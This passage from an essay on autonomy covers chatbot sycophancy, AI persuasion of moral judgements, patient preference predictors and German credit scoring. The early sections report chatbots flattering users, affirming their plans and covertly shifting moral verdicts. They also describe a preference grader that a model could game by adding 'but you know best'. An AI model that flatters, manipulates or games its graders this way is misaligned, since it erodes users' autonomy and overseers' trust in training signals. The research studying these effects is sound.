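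Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations flagged on any of the three measures than to the average conversation. They also approved more often than average when they had apparently come to believe something false. They approved much less often when there were signs that they had acted against their own values, but those signs often include regret. The ratings don't show that users would have liked a more independent answer less, because they weren't offered one. Still, the ratings are a warning to companies that train chatbots on users' approval.

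Besides approval, Anthropic trains Claude using preference models, which predict which of several responses is best. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over. Picking the responses it scored highest did not much change the share that took over.

The grader in this test sometimes rated identical advice differently depending on whether the chatbot had added something like "but you know best". A chatbot trained to do well on such a rating could learn to add the phrase and change nothing else, as Goodhart's law would predict.

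The main ratings have a similar problem, because Opus can't compare a user's decision with values she hasn't expressed. It may flag a woman who has thought about her divorce for a year and only wants help with the letter, and miss one who accepts a new view of her marriage after two polite messages. Opus is also an Anthropic model rating conversations with Anthropic's models. Sharma and colleagues have published the instructions they gave it, so other researchers can repeat the analysis with other raters and other chatbots.

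### Chatbots that argue about right and wrong

Experiments can detect changes in moral judgement that users wouldn't notice or report. Several results suggest that users have little protection against these changes, although *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) gives a reason to expect few of them: moral judgement is partly emotional, and people tend to distrust an algorithm's advice because it has no human mind.

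In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), people judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several lives by sacrificing one. A language model then argued against their judgement. About 32% reversed it when the sacrifice meant switching the trolley to another track, and about 37% when it meant pushing a person off a footbridge. No group heard counterarguments from a human, so the experiment can't show that people yield more easily to a machine than to a person. People may also give up a view they just formed about an unfamiliar problem more readily than one they have lived by.

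Changing one's mind after a good argument is part of governing one's own life. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice against sacrificing one person to save five swayed people whether or not it came with an argument. This is more worrying, because people who follow advice given without reasons have nothing to weigh and are therefore deferring. A later experiment by Landes and colleagues found that people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. Both results could be right if a bad reason puts people off more than no reason does.

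*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed eight of them with a chatbot. For four of the conversations, the researchers instructed the chatbot to make the person's judgement stricter or more lenient. Those judgements moved in the intended direction, with effect sizes (*d*) between 0.74 and 1.58, while the other four conversations produced no change. Participants didn't notice the attempts to persuade them, and liked both versions of the chatbot equally.

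Two weeks later, the effects had grown to between 1.04 and 2.07. Effects that grow after a short conversation need replication in a larger group. The participants' views on punishment didn't change, so "moral values" in the title may be too broad. They changed their verdicts on particular scenarios, but it isn't clear that they came to care about different things.

### Advice that agrees with the user

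Outside such experiments, a chatbot is more likely to agree with people than to argue with them. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model were less willing afterwards to resolve the conflict than people who used a less sycophantic one. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

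The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. If that explains the result, the chatbot's reply determined which question the user considered. A man who has quarrelled with his brother could ask whether he was right or how the quarrel looked to his brother. Even an accurate reply makes an apology seem unnecessary if it addresses only the first question.

The same work found chatbots more sycophantic than people, but its human advice came overwhelmingly from Reddit, a discussion site where users expect argument. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and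 some decided without any discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

In 87% of conversations, ChatGPT affirmed what the person planned to do, compared with 47% for human advisers. People rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But they donated an average of £25.80 after talking to it, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance. Only 64% of those advised by a human believed they were talking to one, though the donation results were the same when the researchers excluded those who didn't.

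The experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect. With about 140 decision-makers in each group, the chatbot could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1, compared with no advice. People who had already stated a preference and found most advisers content with it also had little reason to change.

One result shows how far a chatbot can adapt to the person it is advising. ChatGPT gave all £97 to charity all 20 times it was asked directly how to split the money. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It evidently didn't impose its own answer, but a person who wanted an independent opinion got one that had already moved towards theirs.

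Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, also found less harm than expected. Their experiment had 1,500 participants and covered 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. Most of the experts they surveyed had predicted that AI advice would reinforce people's initial leanings, but on average it moved people away from them. Greater sycophancy weakened this effect, but the information in the advice usually outweighed the flattery. Participants didn't prefer the more sycophantic versions.

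That last result seems to contradict the experiment on personal conflicts and the approval ratings on Claude.ai. The subject of the advice may explain the difference. Someone choosing between two investments wants to know which is better, while someone describing a quarrel may mainly want to hear that she wasn't at fault. If so, results from economic decisions are weak evidence about the conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found the most problems.

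### Whether choices become more alike

Millions of people consult the same few models, so even advice that suits each of them could make their choices more similar. The effect is clearest when AI does the choosing. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that the choices AI agents made for people were less distinctive and less diverse than the choices people made themselves. The size of the effect depended on the agents' design.

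Advice leaves the final choice to the person, and the evidence on whether it makes people's choices more alike is mixed. In the donation experiment, the amounts ChatGPT suggested varied about as much as human advisers' suggestions (standard deviations of £18.40 and £16.30). The chatbot's agreeableness had an unexpected benefit, because adapting to each person kept it from pushing everyone towards the same sum. But the advice that Conlon and Schwardmann studied pulled people away from their first leanings, which could make their choices more alike.

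People can make more similar choices without losing autonomy. If a hundred people avoid a loan because they learn it has a hidden fee, each has made a better-informed decision that they would endorse. They would have more reason to worry if they all sent the same apology to different friends. Researchers would have to ask what people's choices had in common and whether each person could give their own reasons for them.

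### Following advice and feeling better

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute with a representative sample of 2,302 members of the British public. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group.

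People weren't detectably more cautious when more was at stake. Even with high-stakes advice, more than 60% of those who received it said they had followed it. But these are self-reports, and "following advice" can mean very little. Someone who was going to ring her mother anyway can truthfully say she did what the chatbot suggested. The high figure for hobbies suggests that many people readily say they followed advice.

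The advice didn't make people happier than a chat about hobbies. Wellbeing was slightly lower in the advice group immediately afterwards, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes on a problem, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Giving GPT-4o personal information about the user raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and slightly improved later wellbeing, compared with advice that wasn't personalised.

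The effects of longer use have differed by product. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that a month with a chatbot designed to seek a closer relationship had no discernible effect on people's emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial of an app built to improve wellbeing, users reported more positive emotions than the comparison group.

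None of these trials measured autonomy, and wellbeing is a poor substitute for it. People may feel relieved because a chatbot has decided for them, or miserable for a month after finally working out what they want from their marriage.

### Seeing options and finding words

A good adviser can also strengthen a person's autonomy by pointing out choices she had missed. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) reports that employed adults who set goals with an AI made more progress on them over two weeks. Although the exercise was about careers, the AI conversations brought up a broader range of goals than fixed exercises did. This is some evidence that a conversation can widen what people consider, but the comparison of goals was exploratory, and a language model sorted the goals. It would take a longer study to show whether the goals fit people's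 own values any better.

The quality of the advice matters too, since many people have nobody wise to ask. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), people who give advice for a living, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, compared language models' advice on everyday wellbeing with the most popular replies on Reddit. Without knowing which was which, they ranked the models' advice higher overall and for warmth and effectiveness. But they judged only single replies, and an excellent reply may not help the reader think better about her next problem.

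A chatbot can also help people speak for themselves. Someone who freezes in arguments might practise asking for a pay rise, and a man writing in his third language might be able to tell his landlord exactly what is wrong. The rating rules in the Claude.ai study allow for this kind of help and don't flag a user who rehearses a hard conversation with her boss over 25 messages, with the chatbot playing the boss and commenting on her tone.

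These experiments didn't test whether such practice works. A future experiment could randomly assign people who dread a difficult conversation to rehearse it with a chatbot, get a script from it, or prepare alone. A month later, each person would face a new conversation without help, and listeners who didn't know how each had prepared would judge how clearly they made their case. Comparing the groups would also test for deskilling, which the Claude.ai study couldn't do. The participants could also say whether they had made the case they wanted to.

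Friends also give people practice, so it matters whether a chatbot adds to their advice or replaces it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They report that seeking advice from AI can affect how willing people say they are to seek it from other people. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. But everyone in the study used a chatbot, so some of the changes may come from answering the same questions five days in a row.

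A chatbot relies mainly on the user's own account, even if it remembers earlier conversations or has read a long questionnaire about her. If she describes her husband as cold, it can't compare that description with its own observations of the couple. It can usefully ask what he would say, but the answer will still come from her. A friend who knows them both may have noticed that he goes quiet when he is worried, and that she has talked about nothing but the new job for weeks.

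## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

Unlike someone using a chatbot, a patient in a coma can't ignore advice she dislikes, and somebody else has to decide about her treatment. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, most deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, but very few of the patients can take part in it.

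In many countries, doctors then ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, for a substituted judgement. A daughter's task, for example, is to tell doctors what her father would have wanted, even if she wants him kept alive as long as possible. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of this standard. One is the factual question of what the patient would decide in this situation if he were able to. The other is the moral claim that doctors ought to act on the answer. Software could help only with the factual question. If nobody can answer it, doctors go by the patient's best interests instead.

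### How often relatives are right

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a review of surrogates' accuracy that the same researchers had published the year before. The review pooled 16 studies with the same basic design. Researchers described hypothetical illnesses to patients who could still make decisions and asked which treatments they would want. Each patient's surrogate separately predicted the answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, can't breathe without a machine, and probably won't wake up. The question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops.

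*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that, across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios, surrogates correctly predicted what patients would choose about 68% of the time (95% confidence interval 63% to 72%). They were right 79% of the time about treatment in the patient's current health, but only 58% of the time about treatment in dementia, which often leaves people unable to decide.

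Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and doctors were less accurate than either. Discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy in the pooled studies, although *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. That later review found a median accuracy of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

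Chance, which is 50% on a yes-or-no question, is the wrong baseline for judging surrogates if most people want the same thing. Supporters of prediction software often use it when they call surrogates only slightly better than chance. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 pairs whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke.

| | Patient wanted the drug | Patient refused it |
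|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicted yes | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicted no | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates got 192 of 200 answers right, or 96%. A stranger who said yes every time would have got 195 right. The surrogates' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was only 0.18. They recognised just one of the five patients who would have refused. The accuracy of a relative or a program therefore needs to be compared with the score from always giving the most common answer.

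### From opinion polls to a model of one person

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that used no information about the individual patient. They took it from polls of Americans. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. Otherwise, it predicts that she will refuse. The rule predicted 78.5% of patients' answers correctly, and their surrogates predicted 78.4%. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because the scenarios were easier. The comparison also favoured the rule a little, because the researchers left out scenarios that the polls didn't cover.

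Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal for a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about hypothetical illnesses and record their age, religion, education, attitudes and experiences. A statistical model would then estimate what someone with a given patient's characteristics would probably want.

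Researchers took another decade to build one with machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic data, one on data likely to be in health records, and one on richer personal information. The most accurate model was right 70.6% of the time, and all three did better than the participants' partners. The comparison with partners is the stronger result because the models and the partners were predicting the same people's answers. The 70.6% is hard to judge on its own because if, say, 65% of participants wanted resuscitation, a program that always answered yes would be right 65% of the time.

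In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose going further, with a system they call the P4. They start with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no advance directive (instructions for her treatment if she couldn't decide), and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue tube feeding. A population model might show that most young women like her would refuse it.

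Earp and colleagues would instead fine-tune a language model, training an existing model further on S's emails, social media posts, health records, questionnaire answers and choices between hypothetical treatments, for example, so that its answers reflect hers. The model might predict that S, unlike most women her age, would want feeding to continue. It would also estimate how certain she would be and how much say she would want her family to have.

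In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) replied to their critics, but they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The page omits the number of participants and what they were agreeing with. If they saw the prototype's suggestion before answering, it may have persuaded some of them.

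Other results suggest that language models don't easily learn how one patient differs from another. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Given 28 of each patient's choices, GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70% of the others. In a test with fewer examples, its accuracy was 53% with five and 64% with ten, and improved little with more. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* attributes accuracy of this order to homogeneous data, so these results reveal little about how well a model would predict the choices of patients with unusual wishes.

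In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), giving language models 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a donated kidney hardly improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small conventional model trained on the same 20 decisions got 82% right in one version of the task, so the examples contained the necessary information. The language models were given the examples only in their prompts, and fine-tuning might work better. The decisions were also about other people's treatment rather than the person's own.

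Earp and colleagues are encouraged by an experiment in which language models simulated 1,052 people after two-hour interviews. The models matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues compare this favourably with surrogates, but the 85% is relative to people's own consistency, not the share of answers the models got right. If someone repeats 80% of her own answers, a model that does 85% as well gets 68% right (0.85 × 0.80), the same as the surrogates' average.

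Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) note in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital had adopted a predictor 18 years after the first proposal. They attribute this to the design, arguing that researchers have been building imitation advance directives that give a few general preferences, while an intensive-care team needs help with a specific decision at a specific time.

### What supporters hope for

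Supporters think better predictions would give more patients the treatment they would have wanted. This matters most for patients with no relatives to ask, since even a mediocre prediction may be better than no information about their wishes. Critics reply that hospitals should put the money into advance directives. Well-designed programmes persuade more people to write them, but a review that Earp and colleagues cite found no evidence that such planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals.

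The other hope is that a prediction might make families feel less alone with the responsibility for decisions that many surrogates find agonising. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions, 21 of whom supported the idea. The other five said they wouldn't use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Surrogates also wanted to control how the software was used, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care.

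But a prediction could also make things worse for a family. A son who chooses to continue treatment despite a 90% prediction that the patient would refuse it may torment himself in a way he wouldn't have without the number. Earp and colleagues accept that such conflicts could cause stress and want to test whether they do.

### The patient's own reasons

The philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin object that predictions from group data leave out a patient's own reasons. Suppose a model uses a retired farmer's rural postcode to help predict that he would refuse a ventilator. He might well refuse, but his reason would be that he doesn't want to burden his sons, and he might be insulted to learn that the model had used his postcode.

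Defenders of the predictor reply that the model uses the farmer's postcode as evidence of what he would choose, not as his reason for choosing it. Earp and colleagues add that people don't demand reasons from human surrogates. If the farmer's son remembers him saying that he never wanted to be on a machine, doctors will take that seriously even if the son doesn't know why he said it. A personalised model would also rely on the farmer's own words. It might cite an old email about a friend's father who could no longer communicate after a stroke, in which the farmer wrote that he would never want to live like that.

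The evidence in such an email is valuable, but the model's explanation may not be. A language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its prediction, so the family would need to read the email themselves. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped build the Swiss predictor, warn that a fine-tuned model may fall back on the most common view in its original training data. It could then sound like the farmer while giving the majority's answer. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that testing can resolve. Until it is resolved, the older kind of predictor has the advantage that nobody would mistake its output for the farmer's own words.

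Marchegiani raises a dilemma in the title of a 2026 paper, *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. The case of S suggests how this dilemma might arise. If she once wrote that she would never want tube feeding, her husband can show the doctors that message, and they don't need a model of her. If she wrote only about work and holidays, it is unclear what a model could learn about her wishes on tube feeding. One possible reply is that searching 20,000 emails would already be useful, and that many small signs might together indicate a preference that no single message contains. The second claim would need testing on people who have written a lot but never about medical care.

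Even an accurate prediction can reflect a mistrust of doctors that the patient would have been better off without. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of historical mistrust. A woman may want every possible treatment because of her faith, or because she fears that doctors will give up on her too soon. Her record would look the same either way, but if she was afraid, a doctor she trusted might have changed her mind.

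Another critic, Schwan, asks whether a P4 should predict what a patient would choose or what fits her deepest values. A patient terrified of needles, for example, might refuse an injection that she would want on reflection. Earp and colleagues think a P4 should predict what fits her values. That seems right, but it makes the software harder to check. Researchers can compare a predicted choice with the one a healthy person makes in a hypothetical scenario, but they have no similar record of her deepest values. The choice she makes while healthy may also differ from what she would want once she was ill.

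### What nobody wrote down

Critics also doubt that a person's digital traces contain the right information. People present a flattering version of themselves on social media. They express a good deal through gestures and tone, and they sometimes change profoundly after a religious experience or a bereavement without writing about it.

Earp and colleagues answer that families also work from old memories, and that patients may exaggerate their piety or devotion when they plan their care with relatives in the room. They add that people could decide in advance which data the software may use, and that later versions could learn from video and sound. So relatives and advance directives share the problem, but their gaps may differ from the software's. A sister who never read S's emails may remember how S behaved when their grandmother was dying, so combining her memories with the software's prediction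 could be better than relying on either alone. The Swiss study compared models with partners. A useful next experiment would give some partners the model's prediction and test whether they became more accurate than both the model and unaided partners.

### What relatives do besides predict

Some philosophers think a family's deliberation has value of its own. Relatives who talk together about who their mother was are caring for her, and they will have to live with the decision. On one version of this view, the family has a right to decide regardless of what she wanted, which conflicts with the law in many places. A more modest version is that patients want their families involved. Earp and colleagues respond with a survey in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. They also intend the P4 to supplement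 the family's discussion, and would usually let relatives decline to use it.

Clinicians can come to defer to a prediction even when using it is optional. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* describes a hypothetical family who believe that continued treatment no longer fits their mother's values and identity, while the software predicts otherwise. Because courts prefer substituted judgement to best interests where it is available, the clinical team might feel bound by the prediction. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors, and that a conflicting prediction might reveal that a son is really thinking about his own grief or the cost of care. This is a benefit, but only if the family can also persuade the team to depart from the prediction. A hospital could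 check this by recording how often teams do so and whose evidence persuaded them.

The focus on accuracy may also change what people expect of a good surrogate. The 68% figure measures how well relatives predict yes-or-no answers, which is an important part of what they do, but only part. They also notice that a patient is frightened, or ask for a second opinion about the prognosis. If hospitals came to judge relatives mainly by how well they predict, that would be redefinition, and software could outperform relatives by the new standard without doing the rest of what they do. This is only a possibility so far, since no hospital uses the software.

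### A patient whom nobody asks

Suppose Anna, who is 60 and fully able to make decisions, has early-stage cancer. Surgery offers slightly better odds of survival but would leave her with permanent numbness. Radiotherapy would mean weeks of exhaustion. Her doctor tells her that he has booked the surgery and that nobody needs to ask which she wants, because the system predicts her answer with 99% certainty. Suppose also that the prediction is correct.

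Anna will get the treatment she prefers, but the doctor still wronged her by treating the prediction as if it were her decision. The 1% chance of error doesn't fully explain her complaint, because she could make the same complaint if the system were never wrong. Nor was she wronged by the prediction alone. If the doctor had sealed it in an envelope, asked Anna what she wanted, and later found that the two answers matched, she would have lost nothing.

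Other people can satisfy Anna's preferences without her knowledge, but a choice is something she makes. When she chooses surgery, she gives the surgeon permission to operate and takes some responsibility for the result. She can ask a question that brings up a third option, and she may discover what she wants only while she is deciding. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon discusses reasons of this kind in his work on the value of choice. Anna could also choose to defer to the system by telling the doctor to do whatever it recommends.

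Someone who cares only about results could argue that people resent being bypassed because predictions are often wrong, and that they would have no reason to resent it if the prediction were perfect. This fits some small decisions. Anna will probably be pleased if a waiter brings her usual coffee before she orders. The argument is less convincing for an operation, where most people would want the doctor to ask even if they already knew their answer.

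The example applies much less to S. Anna's doctor could have asked her, but the doctors treating S can only compare predictions of what she would have said, from her husband, her parents and perhaps a program. None of these predictions is her choice, so using the program doesn't take a decision away from her. Her doctors can still try to treat her according to her values, which is the part of autonomy called authenticity, and a more accurate prediction would help them do it. A post on a BMJ blog takes the stricter view that giving patients the "right" treatment isn't enough to respect their autonomy. It defends tools like the P4 on other grounds, such as honouring a patient's unique identity and relieving surrogates.

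The distinction still matters for patients who made a choice earlier. If S had named her husband as her surrogate, refused to let her emails be used or written an advance directive, doctors who overrode her because a program seemed more accurate would be treating her much as Anna's doctor treated Anna. It also matters for patients who may recover. Someone too drowsy to decide in the morning may be able to decide by the afternoon. Earp and colleagues count speed among the possible advantages of a P4, but a quick prediction also gives a busy team a reason not to wait.

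Predictions may be most useful before people lose the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion from two of their critics, Ballantyne and Style, that a P4 could draft an advance directive for a healthy person to correct and approve. She would then be making the choice herself, provided she read the draft carefully. But correcting a long medical form takes a lot of effort, so she might let mistakes stand, as participants in the labelling experiment did. A clinic could reduce this risk by asking her the most important questions before showing her the program's predictions.

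## Credit scores and the right to a human decision

A patient usually knows better than any program which treatment she wants, but a loan applicant may not know whether she will be able to repay, and she has an incentive to say she will. Lenders therefore rely on predictions. In Germany, the best-known predictions come from SCHUFA, a private company with data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country.

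Suppose Jana, a 34-year-old physiotherapist, has lived in the same flat in Kassel for ten years and has never missed a payment. She takes a better-paid job in Leipzig, moves there, and opens a cheaper current account that comes with her first credit card. Three months later she applies to a bank for a €12,000 loan to buy a used car, and the bank's software rejects her application.

### How SCHUFA arrives at a score

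A SCHUFA score estimates how likely someone is to meet their financial obligations. *Neuer Schufa-Score*, an article on netzpolitik.org, reports that SCHUFA gets its data from about 10,000 partner companies, including banks and credit card firms. SCHUFA used to combine about 250 criteria in a way it kept secret. In March 2026 it introduced a new score of 100 to 999 points, which people can work out themselves by adding up their points on twelve criteria.

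The new SCHUFA score gives up to 264 points, about a quarter of the maximum, for having no payment defaults on record, according to mobiflip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*. The other points depend on factors such as how long a person has had a bank account, whether she has a mortgage, and how often companies have inquired about her. Income and savings don't count. A man with more than €300,000 at his disposal and no debts got 695 points, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a complaints report from the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv).

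SCHUFA rates a score of 776 points or more "excellent", and about 62% of people reach that. Another 20% are rated "good" (709 to 775) and 8% "acceptable" (642 to 708). About 2% score lower, and 8% get no score because they have open payment defaults.

The table shows what Jana's move did to her points.

| Criterion | Before the move | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 63 | 0 |
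| Inquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards in the past year | 117 | 82 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 24 (no card) | 0 (new card) |
| Total for these three | 204 | 82 |

If she had 800 points in Kassel, she now has 678. She has dropped from "excellent" to "acceptable" even though she hasn't missed a payment and earns more than before. The loss could have been larger, but SCHUFA counts several applications within 28 days as one. After a year, she will get 23 points for her card, one fewer than SCHUFA gives people who have no card.

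SCHUFA justifies the address criterion with statistics showing that people who have recently moved are more likely to get into payment difficulties. But the score doesn't account for why someone moved, and the pattern may not hold for people who move for a better-paid job.

Banks don't have to follow the score. They also look at income and spending and apply their own criteria, so a bank could lend to Jana based on her payslips. Some lenders may do that, while others may refuse nearly everyone below a certain score. The law treats these two kinds of lender differently.

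### Who makes the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. A law that authorises such decisions must also contain suitable safeguards.

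SCHUFA used to argue that Article 22 didn't apply to it, because it only supplied a number and the lender decided. A lender refused an applicant, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The case went from a court in Wiesbaden to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in December 2023 (C-634/21).

The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. The calculation is automated, and it seriously affects the applicant if the lender draws strongly on it, since a low score then almost always leads to a refusal. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how the score was calculated, but not from SCHUFA, which did. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), Article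 22 therefore prohibits scoring when the score is decisive for the lender, unless an exception applies. The Court left it to the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, according to a summary by PwC.

This reasoning applies well beyond loans. Under the ruling, a score can still fall under Article 22 when a person makes the formal decision, if she hardly ever departs from the score. But it is hard to prove how much she relies on it. A clerk who refuses 95 out of 100 applicants with low scores may be simply following the score, or she may have read each file and agreed with the score.

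In February 2025 the Court ruled on what a company has to explain about an automated decision (C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn which procedure and principles were actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because the customer couldn't understand it. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

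If Jana learned from such an explanation that ten years at one address would have given her 63 more points, she would know that nobody suspects her of missing payments and that she should send her payslips and new employment contract.

### What changed in Germany and the EU

Despite the ruling against automated scoring, the German parliament allowed it on certain conditions, using the exception for national laws. According to iff (2026), a research institute for financial services, parliament passed a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act in April 2026 as part of a consumer credit law that takes effect on 20 November.

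According to the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the federal law gazette, companies may not base such scores on age, gender, names, social media data, payments into and out of bank accounts, address data, or sensitive data such as health records. They must be able to show by a recognised statistical method that the data they do use are relevant. On request, they must tell a person which of her data they used, which criteria mattered most, how informative the score is and who received it. She can contest a decision based on the score, give her own view and have a human decide.

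Some of the banned data would have helped Jana, because her bank account would show her higher salary. It would also show where she shops and which doctors she pays. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, objected that banning address and account data without exceptions endangers fraud prevention and goes against consumers' interests. Jana can still show her payslips to the bank, and she decides who sees them.

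It isn't clear whether "address data" includes how long someone has lived at an address, a factor worth up to 94 points. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026*, a press text from the operator of a finance website, predicts that regulators and courts will settle the question. If they decide that this factor is included, Jana's move will stop counting against her.

The ban on using age still allows scores to use things that depend on age. SCHUFA doesn't use a person's age, but it does use the age of their credit card, and only a card at least 15 years old earns the full 81 points. Since banks give cards with a credit line only to adults, nobody under 33 can get all 81. One 22-year-old complained to an advice centre that SCHUFA was treating the ordinary circumstances of his age as risks.

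SCHUFA says individuals and companies now see the same score for the first time. But it will keep using separate older scores for particular industries and clients until the end of 2028 at the latest, according to UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new data protection rules*. Jana may therefore check a score that her bank doesn't use. Credit checks will become more common, because from 20 November many "buy now, pay later" offers will require one.

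The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which it classes as high-risk. Lenders must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These people must be able to interpret the output, overrule it, and stay aware of automation bias. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask the lender to explain the system's role in it and the main reasons for it. The Omnibus law of July 2026 postponed the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027. Under a German law published in the Bundesgesetzblatt in July 2026, the financial regulator BaFin will supervise the AI systems that banks use in their regulated business. It is debatable whether a table of points that a customer can add up by hand counts as an AI system.

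In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 to list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. This proposal was in a separate bill from the Omnibus on AI, which left Article 22 unchanged. In June 2026, vzbv still described the article as protecting consumers from purely automated decisions.

### Living by the score

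Jana can look up what SCHUFA rewards, whereas job applicants have to guess what hiring software is looking for. Before she took the job, she could also have estimated how much moving would lower her score. Bethmann reported in *Schufa startet Transparenz-Offensive nach Kritik* that users would be able to simulate how a new loan, for example, would affect their score, and so actively manage their creditworthiness.

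vzbv evaluated complaints that reached consumer advice centres between March and May 2026, in which people reported feeling forced to consider their credit score when they thought about changing provider or signing a contract. One man who regularly compared prices complained of losing points whenever he switched. vzbv selected particularly striking cases, so they aren't evidence of how common this is, and some people may have misunderstood the rules. SCHUFA gives the full 99 points to anyone with no more than one inquiry from outside banking in the past year, so a single change of electricity supplier shouldn't lower the score.

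Whether it is bad to live by the score depends on what people do to raise it. Someone who pays her bills on time to protect her points becomes a more reliable customer, but keeping a credit card for 15 years only for the points raises her score without making her more reliable. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law. In Jana's case the score rewards the wrong decision, because turning down the better-paid job would have kept her 63 points but left her less able to repay a loan.

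The people in vzbv's report resent the score, so they have adapted to it without making it a goal of their own. Keeping the rules secret wouldn't have spared them the pressure, since people who don't know the rules follow rumours about them. SCHUFA can relieve some of the pressure by changing the formula. It cut the weight of inquiries from 40% in the old score for banks to about 20%, so people can compare offers with less risk to their scores.

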